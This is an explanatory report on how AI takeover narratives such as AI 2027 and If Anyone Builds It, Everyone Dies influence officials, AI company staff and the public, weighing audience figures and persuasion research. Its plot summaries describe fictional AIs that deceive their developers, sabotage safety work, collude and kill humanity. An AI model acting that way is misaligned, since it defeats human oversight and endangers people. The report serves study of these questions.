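# The Influence of AI Takeover Narratives on Policymakers, AI Company Staff and the Public

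## What AI takeover narratives are and what counts as influence

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. A takeover narrative is a detailed, step-by-step account of how one could happen. It includes a company, a series of AI models and a point at which people lose control, and it usually gives dates. Forecasts, book chapters, videos and novels can all take this form. Most writing about AI takeover instead argues for the danger from general claims, for instance that developers cannot reliably choose the goals of a very capable system, and does not describe a particular course of events.

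Two works from 2025 dominate the discussion. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), is a scenario that a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, put online on 3 April. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) belongs to the same debate, as does *AI 2040*, the 2026 sequel to *AI 2027*. In the sequel, the AI Futures Project calls for an international slowdown, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

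AI takeover narratives share a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Existential risk is the risk that humans go extinct or permanently lose control over the future.

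Timelines are beliefs about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Forecasters usually state them as a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened, and they revise them often. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. (The milestone is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for their work.)

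### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, worked on governance at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, until a public split in 2024. In 2021 he had written a blog post forecasting AI up to 2026, and people took the sequel seriously because of that post's track record. Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* called the older predictions shockingly accurate. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who leads the all-time rankings of a forecasting programme at the think tank RAND, and Thomas Larsen, who founded an advocacy group, the Center for AI Policy. Romeo Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging, and the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page credits him with "the fun parts". Any effect on readers may therefore owe as much to his skill as a storyteller as to the forecasting.

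The scenario is divided into dated chapters, a few for 2025 and 2026 and then one for almost every month of 2027. Charts, numerical footnotes and research supplements accompany the story. The team wrote it one period at a time, asking each time what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they discarded the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants role-play governments, companies or AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people.

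The plot follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses each of its AI models to speed up research on the next. In February 2027 China steals the model Agent-2. By March its successor, Agent-3, codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The company announces AGI in July. By September Agent-4 makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, and it is secretly planning to make its successor loyal to itself. Agent-3 and the safety team find signs of sabotage but no proof. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House imposes a joint oversight committee on OpenBrain. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

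The September chapter also explains how Agent-4 became misaligned, and this explanation is the closest the scenario comes to abstract argument. OpenBrain has a written specification of how its models should behave, but training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of training aims at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions, it cannot distinguish honest answers from ones that only look honest. Training therefore strengthens whatever tendencies score best, which in Agent-4 are drives to succeed at tasks and advance AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare Agent-4 to a chief executive who complies with regulations only as far as he must.

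The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins the government's trust by being extremely useful. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace between their countries and merge their interests in a single successor, which kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 and catch them in contradictory lies. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds new models whose reasoning people can read. Humans keep control, but a small committee directs the AIs, and by 2030 countries are joining a world government under obvious American control.

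*AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy" and says that its scenario is not a recommendation. In a footnote, which *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* reproduces, the authors say they hope the events do not happen. To encourage public debate, they offer $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario, $100 for finding an error, and at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast.

A story with one catastrophic branch and one hopeful branch probably can't avoid recommending something. In an appendix, the team concedes that it thinks slowing down is the better choice at the fork, though it rejects many other decisions in that branch. Inference Magazine recommended reading the story both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convince. These two readings make the story's influence harder to interpret, because an alarmed reader may have been convinced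 by the trend lines or just frightened by the ending.

The scenario's forecast is easy to misread. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that detail gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even unlikely ones. The title also caused trouble because 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI when the scenario came out, while their medians were somewhat later. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested thinking of the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

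The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* explains why the most likely story differs from the median. Suppose a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening and delaying AI. Each is unlikely, so none belongs in the most plausible story. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story without delays can therefore follow the most likely outcome at every step and still probably be too fast overall.

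So far, events have moved somewhat more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on the measurable predictions at roughly 65% of the forecast pace. A later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to about 70–90%.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that works on AI risk, and Soares is its president. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes their thesis as the claim that loss of control is "the default outcome" of building superhuman AI. Their claim is slightly more qualified than the book's title. A sympathetic *Book Review* describes it as the claim that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions, with anything close to current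 techniques, though the reviewer would add "probably". The book ends in advocacy, and its publisher, Penguin, describes it as a call for an immediate halt.

The book is mostly argument but contains a lot of fiction. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* noted that every chapter opens with a parable and that the middle section is a near-future story. In it, a company called Galvanic develops an AI called Sable, which kills off humanity with an engineered form of cancer. According to the book's companion website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares chose this setup because it was "plausible and easy to write", made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge, and kept the AI's expansion especially slow and easy to understand compared with other plausible versions.

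The Sable story illustrates a conclusion that the rest of the book is supposed to establish, so it can't be proved wrong by a date passing. *AI 2027* has a different aim. It gives Kokotajlo and colleagues' best guess at what will happen and when, which they can compare with events.

Critics have asked whether the book's argument relies too much on its story. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, objected that the story depends on a very rapid jump in AI capability, which the book barely defends. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, listed three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A story has to answer all three for its plot to proceed, and an absorbed reader may not notice that the author chose the answers.

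The book is therefore a mixed case. If a reader changes their mind after finishing it, the cause could be the argument, the parables, Sable, or some combination, and asking the reader may not settle which. The film version has the same problem. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its own retelling explains that the producers had to fit both the story and the core arguments into a 40-minute video. They cut plot points for simplicity and made Sable more like present-day systems, so two people who both know "the Sable story" may know different versions.

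### Four steps from reading to decision

For a narrative to affect what governments or companies do, someone has to encounter it (exposure), change their beliefs because of it (change of belief), give the issue more time or public comment (change of attention), and then decide differently (change of action). A person can take any of these steps without taking the next.

Suppose a colleague sends a trade ministry official who handles semiconductor exports a link to *AI 2027*. She reads three paragraphs, then leaves for a meeting. The website records a visit, and a year later she may sincerely remember having read it, but her exposure to it was slight.

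If she instead reads to the end, her beliefs may not change, perhaps because she already expected AGI by 2030, which is why the colleague thought of her. Or she may become more worried about Chinese theft of AI models, a point that mattered less to the authors, but no more worried about misalignment.

An official who works on chips might start to worry about misalignment but never raise it, because it falls outside her job and she has no spare time. Her minister might believe none of the takeover narratives but still ask for a briefing because journalists keep bringing them up, which increases attention to the subject without changing anyone's beliefs.

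Finally, suppose Reyes does raise it, and eight months later the ministry tightens its export rules in a way that fits the scenario. If the ministry's lawyers had finished the draft before she opened the link, the scenario did not cause the change. Attribution means showing that without a given work, a change would not have happened, or would have been smaller or later. Resemblance between a plot and a policy does not show this, but there are ways to test for it.

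The number of people who read a narrative is a poor guide to its influence. A million readers with no power over a decision may matter less than one official who reads it while drafting the rule.

### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audience counts | Some exposure | Who looked, how much they took in, whether anything changed |
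| Self-report | A person believes the work affected them | Faulty memory, politeness, the wish to seem informed |
| Public citation | A named person knew of the work and chose to mention it | Whether it changed their view or decorated one they already held |
| Before-and-after surveys | Beliefs moved over some period | What else happened in that period, and who chose to read |
| Randomised experiments | The text itself moved beliefs | Whether the effect lasts, and whether officials respond as survey participants do |
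| Documentary records (memos, drafts, minutes) | A work entered a particular decision at a particular time | Decisions that left no paper, and what would have happened anyway |

The order is only a rule of thumb, because the best evidence differs by step. Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence about belief, since chance alone decides who reads what. They reveal little about action, because no one will randomly assign cabinet members to read the Sable story. The strongest evidence about action comes from documents, which tend to surface years late.

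Much of the readily available evidence is near the top of the table, and much of it comes from people who made or promoted the works. The AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people visited its site within weeks and that team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. The OpenAI talk is good evidence that AI company staff were exposed to the ideas, but it doesn't show that any of them changed their minds. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a programme about the sequel, describe *AI 2027* as "read by millions, including US Vice President Vance". This is also a claim about exposure from people who want the ideas to spread. The project also runs the tabletop exercises and is the source of the claim that many participants found them helpful.

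These groups have reasons to believe in their own influence. The AI Futures Project takes donations, and its staff have built careers on the importance of such forecasts. Its chief operating officer, Jonas Vollmer, also helps manage a venture fund that invested early in Anthropic, a leading AI company, though that investment would not obviously benefit from warnings about AI. MIRI has its president's book to promote. The 80,000 Hours page accompanying the AI in Context video, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, directs viewers towards training and jobs in the field, though it also links to several critiques of the book.

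The groups also do not corroborate one another independently. Larsen used to do research at MIRI, and in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms praised the scenario, said he had told lots of people to read it, and judged the race ending to be the only realistic one.

A source with a stake in the answer can still be accurate, and the AI Futures Project has published information that hurt it. When the team graded its own predictions, one way of averaging put progress at a flattering 75% or 84% of the forecast pace, but the team led with a figure of roughly 65% because they thought it was the better indicator. They also acknowledged an error in a graph they had shared. Claims that go against a source's interest deserve more trust than claims about how many important people were listening. Claims by opponents of AI regulation call for the same caution. They benefit from tracing a rule back to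 science fiction, so they have a motive to exaggerate the influence of these stories.

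## How many people read, watched and reported on the scenarios

The AI Futures Project's early count was almost a million visitors to the *AI 2027* website. This may overstate the number of people, because website statistics usually count devices, so someone who reads on both a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. Later in 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, interviewed Kokotajlo on its podcast and repeated the figure of "something like a million". The host was sure the total was much higher by then but gave no newer count.

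The scenario also spread through interviews, podcasts and videos. Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that 166,000 people watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with Dwarkesh Patel, whose podcast is popular in the technology industry. In the same few weeks, Kokotajlo appeared on *Hard Fork*, the *New York Times* technology podcast, and with Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. He and Lifland also talked to Lawfare. Nate Silver, the election forecaster, and Maria Konnikova, a writer and professional poker player, discussed the scenario on their podcast *Risky Business*. They mostly summarised it, but disagreed about how easily an AI could manipulate people. One YouTube host recapped the scenario page by page without giving his own opinion, asked viewers for theirs and got 575 comments. Much of this coverage retold the plot, so people could know the story well without visiting the website.

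On 15 May 2025, Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) said he had read the scenario quickly and had "about two hours of thinking a lot of pretty dark thoughts". He then had to think about tariffs, the new pope and his children, and set it aside. He still gave the subject a whole episode, in which his listeners heard Kokotajlo stress that this was only one possible scenario and that his own best guess had already moved to 2028. Vance, a later guest on the podcast, said he had read the scenario too.

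### The 80,000 Hours video

Most people who know the plot of *AI 2027* probably learned it from a video. In summer 2025, 80,000 Hours' YouTube channel, AI in Context, released *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, in which Aric Floyd narrates the scenario. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (Messinger, 2025) says the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By late December the video had 8.9 million, 178 times the top of that range, and it later passed 10 million. The channel's second video, about an incident in which Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", is a useful comparison because the same team made it on a similar budget.

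| | *AI 2027* video | Grok video |
|---|---|---|
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | about 1.4 million | about 419,000 |
| Minutes per view (hours × 60 ÷ views) | 9.4 | 9.3 |
| Average share of the video watched | 29% | 35% |
| Direct cost | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Staff time | about 450 hours | about 450 hours (assumed) |
| Total cost, including staff | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
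| Cost per hour watched | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Likes | 363,413 | 156,203 |
| New subscribers | about 197,000 | about 50,000 |

The *AI 2027* video runs for about 34 minutes, so the average view of a little over nine minutes covered a bit more than a quarter of it. At any ordinary speaking pace, nine minutes is too short to reach Floyd's explanation of how the AIs came to have the wrong goals. Some people leave in the first minute and others stay to the end, but the total viewing time of 1.4 million hours is only enough for about 2.5 million complete viewings. Partial views used up many of those hours, so the number of people who saw the ending must be well below 2.5 million.

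The scenario seems to have helped the *AI 2027* video by attracting more viewers, since people watched it and the Grok video for almost exactly the same time. People shared the *AI 2027* video more, and 4% of its traffic came from outside YouTube, compared with 1.1% for the Grok video. The comparison is imperfect because the *AI 2027* video had been out three months longer and had the novelty of a first release. Still, other channels also did well with the subject. Messinger notes that a BBC World Service video about *AI 2027* did exceptionally well for the BBC, and that the YouTuber Mithuna's version did 8.1 times as well as her average.

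Messinger also credits the presenter, the cinematic look and repeated testing of titles and thumbnails. 80,000 Hours promoted the video in a newsletter that goes to 500,000 people, many of whom presumably already knew about AI risk. The newsletter's subscribers can't account for most of the audience. The share of people who clicked on the video when YouTube showed it to them rose over time, as the video began reaching people who weren't subscribers.

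The channel also doesn't appear to have simply bought its views. *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch, 2025) compared the cost-effectiveness of AI safety channels. One of the creators it rated replied that paid advertising inflates some of the view counts, and suggested checking the ratio of likes to views. A podcast with 20,000 views and 50 likes, a ratio of 0.25%, has probably paid for much of its audience. The *AI 2027* video has a ratio of about 4%. It also got far more viewing per dollar than advertising would buy. Abramovitch estimated that a dollar spent promoting a YouTube video buys about 8 minutes of viewing, whereas the *AI 2027* video got about 525 minutes per dollar (84 million minutes for $160,000). He put the video's cost lower, at $126,000, because he had a lower estimate for staff time.

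One online critic argued that the video should have told viewers prominently that the forecast rests heavily on its authors' personal guesses, that its timelines model gives early dates almost regardless of the data, and that it relies on a disputed graph, from the evaluation group METR, of how long a task AI systems can complete. The critic also thought the video implied that most experts agreed with the scenario. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought existing approaches were unlikely to scale up to AGI. The survey is now old by the field's standards, but it was recent when the video came out.

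The video's opening partly supports the critic. Floyd introduces *AI 2027* as "a thoroughly researched report from a thoroughly impressive group of researchers" and dwells on Kokotajlo's record. He then tells viewers that it predicts human extinction "unless we make different choices". Someone who watched only the average nine minutes heard about the researchers' credentials and the extinction warning, but much less of the uncertainty that Kokotajlo volunteered to Douthat. Later in the video, one speaker does hedge somewhat, describing the future as a branching structure of possible outcomes.

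Messinger lists "too speculative" and "fear-mongering" among viewers' complaints, and mentions a critique by Matt Reardon, who thought the video did not really make an argument. The retrospective doesn't address the point about caveats. The channel's third video, its version of the Sable story from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was at least a partial response. The team said that its first two videos had approached the central message indirectly, and that it wanted to present one complete argument for worrying about loss of control. The team also explained where it disagreed with Yudkowsky and Soares, and interviewed people with a range of views on the book.

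### The book's sales and publicity

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out on 16 September 2025 and immediately made the *New York Times* bestseller lists. It ranked seventh for combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to the LessWrong forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. A reader on LessWrong was puzzled that a bestseller had so few Amazon reviews.

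MIRI (2025) reported the seventh place of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a fundraising appeal but did not say how many copies it had sold. Another book's sales give an upper limit. *Bestsellers 09 29 2025* (2025), a list on the State of Indiana's website, ranks Yudkowsky and Soares's book 13th and Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers* second. *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), a Publishers Weekly list dated a week later, shows that McConaughey's book had sold 69,378 copies, 32,348 of them in its second week. That leaves at most 37,030 for its first week, when Yudkowsky and Soares's book was also new. Their book therefore sold fewer than 37,030 hardcovers in the United States that week, and probably far fewer, since ten other titles ranked between the two. This limit excludes e-books and audiobooks. For comparison, Kamala Harris's book sold 170,124 copies in its first week.

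(The 13th place and the eighth place are compatible. The *New York Times* has a separate list for advice books and cookbooks, and five of the twelve titles ahead of the book on the Indiana list appear to be of that kind.)

MIRI worked hard for the ranking, partly by encouraging pre-orders, which count towards a book's first-week sales. Its pre-publication announcement, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, offered two exclusive online events with the authors to people who pre-ordered, and invited designers to compete to make the advertisements. MIRI's *Media Kit* includes artwork for a San Francisco billboard and for adverts on the news site Semafor. In August, *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Barnett, 2025) urged members of the effective altruism movement, many of whom had been hearing about AI risk for years, to buy early. Peter Barnett works at MIRI but was writing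 in a personal capacity.

MIRI was open about how much its supporters helped. *New endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post from the summer before publication, raised the question of how much of the early momentum came from "an initial and unreplicable boost". MIRI (2026) later told supporters that without their help the book might never have made the *New York Times* list. The first-week rank therefore partly reflects how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed with it. The rank was still useful because bookshops and broadcasters pay attention to it, but it is weak evidence of how many sceptics bought a copy.

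The book was not a commercial project, and MIRI said that producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned. In autumn 2026, MIRI was giving away 1,000 e-book copies, which adds to circulation but doesn't indicate demand. By June 2026, MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) listed editions in seven other languages, including Spanish, Korean and Japanese, with German and Mandarin still to come. These editions are clearer evidence of demand abroad, since foreign publishers have to expect some sales.

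### Endorsements and reviews

Yudkowsky and Soares's interviews almost certainly reached more people than their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI (2025) listed CNN, ABC, NPR, CBS and *The Ezra Klein Show* among their appearances, and its fundraising appeal put the views of their interviews and appearances in the millions, without a breakdown. The outlets listed on the book's website range from Steve Bannon's *War Room* to the BBC, and include AARP, an organisation for older Americans. A clip from Soares's talk about the book at Harvard went viral on TikTok.

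The endorsements were just as mixed politically. Bannon, the actor Whoopi Goldberg, the musician Grimes and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke all praised the book. MIRI also collected blurbs from a retired three-star general and several former White House national security officials. Some of the endorsements make weaker claims than the book's title. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, called it "a sober but highly readable book on the very real risks of AI", and Suzanne Spaulding, a former Department of Homeland Security official, wrote that the issue "really demands" attention. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely could agree with either statement. Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned on AI risk for years, went much further and called it "the most important book of the decade".

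Reviewers disagreed about the book, and MIRI described journalists' reactions as "often polarized". *The New Yorker*, *The Guardian* and Audible put it on their best-of-2025 lists. In the libertarian magazine *Reason*, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (Chilson, 2026) objected that the book lacked the extraordinary evidence its extraordinary claim required. Clara Collier found the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". She also criticised the plot's sudden jump in AI capability and pointed out that Yudkowsky's conclusions had stayed the same since his 2008 essays, even though the technology had changed completely.

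Readers argued over Collier's review in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. A MIRI employee replied that she had got basic facts about the book wrong, and that its case had always depended only on how capable the AI was and how precisely people could set its goals, not on which kind of AI came first. A critic answered that an argument for near-certain extinction has to draw on how real AI systems work. Even hostile reviews spread the book's thesis, since someone who read only Chilson's or Collier's now knows what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, along with reasons to reject it.

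### Documentaries

The largest cinema release on the subject was *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, which Focus Features released in the United States on 27 March 2026. In the film, the director Daniel Roher asks whether AI will turn out well. It isn't strictly a takeover narrative, because it presents competing views rather than a single sequence of events. Apple TV's page for the film, *The AI Doc* (2026), lists Yudkowsky and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the cast, and 49 of the 57 reviews counted there were favourable.

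*The AI Doc* (2026) took $646,020 from 786 cinemas on its opening weekend, according to The Numbers. It took 61% less on its second weekend, and its American total after two weeks was $1,271,825. The film's team told MIRI that the film sold around 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, more than the average documentary sells in its entire run. Spread over 786 cinemas, that is about ten tickets per cinema per day. MIRI, whose only involvement was that two of its staff were interviewed, conceded that the film "certainly hasn't reached a critical mass".

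Some of those tickets also went to people who were already persuaded. Before the release, MIRI asked supporters to buy tickets for the opening weekend and bring friends and family. It also suggested that they buy out whole cinemas, and said it might help pay for this. The film has since moved to the streaming service Peacock, where it may have reached a larger and less committed audience, but MIRI's update on the move included no viewing figures.

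Smaller productions have kept appearing. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, released a documentary on the history of AI and how little anyone understands its inner workings. The animation channel Rational Animations adapted a chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Foregone Films made *Seat at the Table*, a 16-minute drama about superintelligence. MIRI promoted all three but gave no audience numbers.

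### How much a view is worth

These audiences overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once. Someone who heard Kokotajlo talk with Patel in April, then visited the website, watched Floyd's video in the summer and bought the book in September would be counted four times. Such a person was probably interested from the start.

Abramovitch tried to get past raw totals with a formula:

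Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa measures how influential the audience is, Qf how well the message comes across, and Qm how closely the message matches what the rater wants people to hear. An average person has a Qa of 1. An audience of only the US president might have a Qa as high as a billion, which would outweigh almost everything else in the formula. Even for ordinary audiences, scores can change greatly with the input data. One creator replied that correcting the viewing and cost data alone raised his score from 18 to 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

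80,000 Hours is also unsure how to value the time people spent watching its video. Messinger expects viewers to be less engaged than readers of the organisation's website and less likely to be the people it most wants to reach, but also less likely to have found it any other way. The retrospective estimates that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour of reading, which makes the video's 1.4 million hours worth about 4,700 to 470,000 hours on the website.

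YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video, changed their beliefs or did anything differently, as Percy pointed out in commenting on the attempts to rate these channels. A reader from an animal charity asked what the team was trying to achieve with its videos. Messinger replied in January 2026 that they had not yet settled on a final measure, "so we don't know how much impact we're having!"

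## When stories persuade better than arguments

Researchers have tested for decades whether stories change people's minds, by giving people a story and then asking them what they believe. The stories were mostly about health, prejudice and crime. A few researchers have recently run similar experiments with material on AI risk, but the older literature is much larger and includes explanations of why a story might persuade.

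### Absorption and doubt

The best-known explanation for why stories can persuade better than arguments is transportation, which means becoming so absorbed in a story that attention, mental images and feelings all centre on its events. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) contrasts this with reading an argument, when people compare it with what they already know and think of objections. Transported readers are too absorbed to do much of that. The story may also feel a little like first-hand experience, and readers who like a character may give extra weight to what that character believes or goes through.

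In three of Green and Brock's four experiments, students read "Murder at the Mall", a story the researchers adapted from a true account in a bestselling book. In the story, a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping centre. It implies that such patients need supervision and that malls are dangerous, but it doesn't argue for either. Afterwards the students answered questions on these subjects and rated how absorbed they had been, using a 15-item scale. The more absorbed half tended to give answers closer to what the story implied. Many of the differences within single experiments could have been due to chance, but they were reliable once Green and Brock pooled all three.

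In the second experiment, 69 students went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. This is the paper's most direct evidence that absorption reduces counter-arguing, though the effect could also run the other way, since a reader who keeps noticing implausible details will find it hard to become absorbed.

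To show that absorption causes belief change, Green and Brock had to control how absorbed readers became, which proved difficult. They told some readers of the murder story to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, but several said afterwards that they had tried and got caught up in the story.

In the fourth experiment, hunting for hard words did make students less absorbed in the story, a milder one about a starving boy and his dog who are stranded on the ice and refuse to harm each other. Students who read it normally scored 4.86 out of 7 on beliefs about loyalty and friendship, compared with 4.65 for the word-hunters and 4.50 for students who hadn't read it. The story therefore moved beliefs by about a third of a point, and the distraction removed more than half of that. The word-hunters also remembered slightly less of the plot. When Green and Brock adjusted for this using a true-or-false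 test, the difference in beliefs between the two groups of readers was no longer statistically significant, but it remained significant under a second kind of adjustment.

Later work suggests that transportation, or absorption in the story, explains only a small part of stories' advantage over other messages. Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined studies comparing the two and estimated an effect of about 0.01 through transportation and 0.13 through everything else.

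Green and Brock told some students that the story was a newspaper report, others that it was fiction, and in one experiment a third group that it was a doctor's dream. The label generally changed neither how absorbed the students were nor what they believed. In online experiments for *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) found that people mostly ignored numbers they knew were false, but that stories they knew were false still influenced their beliefs. People were also more confident after a false story than after a false number, despite being further from the right answer. The effect disappeared when the stories were neutral in tone. The parallel with *AI 2027* is loose, because an honest forecast isn't a false story. Still, a note telling readers that a scenario is only one possibility may temper the scenario's influence less than intended.

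### What the meta-analyses found

The standard meta-analysis of narrative persuasion, which combines the results of many studies, is *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016). Braddock and Dillard found that exposure to a story correlated with beliefs (0.17), attitudes (0.19), intentions (0.17) and behaviour (0.23) that agreed with it, though only five studies had measured behaviour. These effects are modest. With a correlation of 0.17, if you picked one person who had encountered the story and one who hadn't, the first would hold the more story-consistent belief about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the story had no effect.

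These figures show that stories persuade, but not that they persuade better than arguments, because the comparison groups received no relevant message. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) compared stories in film, television and radio both with no relevant message and with non-narrative messages that had the same content. Stories moved people 0.24 standard deviations more than no message or an unrelated one (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). Their estimated advantage over non-narrative messages was 0.23, but this rested on only 14 comparisons and the plausible range ran from −0.13 to 0.60, so stories might have no advantage. For beliefs alone, the estimated advantage over non-narrative messages was 0.008.

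Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be that people choose to watch them. This seems true of *AI 2027*. Millions of people started a half-hour video of the scenario, and probably far fewer would have started a half-hour lecture on why it is hard to specify an AI's goals.

In 14 studies, nearly all about health, Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a small but statistically significant advantage over other messages, of 0.14 standard deviations. Stories did more to change attitudes (0.17) and intentions (0.16), but had no detectable advantage in changing beliefs (0.02).

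In a meta-analysis of health messages, *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (2015), Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence than stories on beliefs and attitudes, but less on intentions. Their explanation is that beliefs and attitudes, like statistics, depend mainly on thinking, whereas intentions, like stories, depend more on feeling. If that is right, a takeover narrative could make someone want to write to their senator without making them think a takeover is any more likely.

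Oschatz and Marker found that stories changed attitudes more than other messages did, while Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics changed them more. The results probably differ because the comparisons did. Oschatz and Marker compared stories with any expository message, including the kind of brochure found in a doctor's waiting room, and a dull brochure is easier for a story to outdo than a striking statistic.

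Subject matter also makes a difference. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling et al., 2020), a meta-analysis of 61 papers, found that anecdotes persuade better than statistics when people are emotionally engaged, as they are when a threat is severe, concerns their health or affects them personally. It found that statistics persuade better when engagement is low, for instance because the threat is mild or falls on others. AI takeover doesn't fit neatly into either category, because extinction is as severe as threats get, but many people regard it as remote, and it isn't a health problem in the ordinary sense. The same scenario might therefore be more persuasive than statistics to a reader who pictures their own children in 2030, and less persuasive to one who thinks of takeover as a problem for other people.

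Climate change and pollution are probably better comparisons for AI risk than cancer screening, because their harm is often distant and spread across many people. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories increased both the sense of risk and the intention to act, while the effect of statistics on attitudes depended more on circumstances, such as whether the figures were local.

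### Why a detailed story feels likely

Most of the stories in this research describe things that have supposedly happened, such as a patient's illness, whereas a takeover narrative describes something that hasn't. Its effect therefore depends partly on whether imagining a future makes it seem more probable, and there is good evidence that it does. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), John Carroll reported asking some people before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group rated the result it had imagined as more likely than the other group did. He found much the same with a college football team's coming season. The usual explanation is that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

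Adding detail to a prediction makes it easier to picture but can only make it less probable. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a combination of claims to be more likely than one of those claims alone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% of respondents chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

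Some critics reply that people read the first option as "a bank teller who isn't a feminist", in which case their answer makes sense. Tversky and Kahneman's test on professional forecasters avoids this problem because nobody saw both options. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. Adding a cause made the suspension seem more than three times as likely.

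A takeover narrative has many more links than this. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is then:

0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 (ten times) = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

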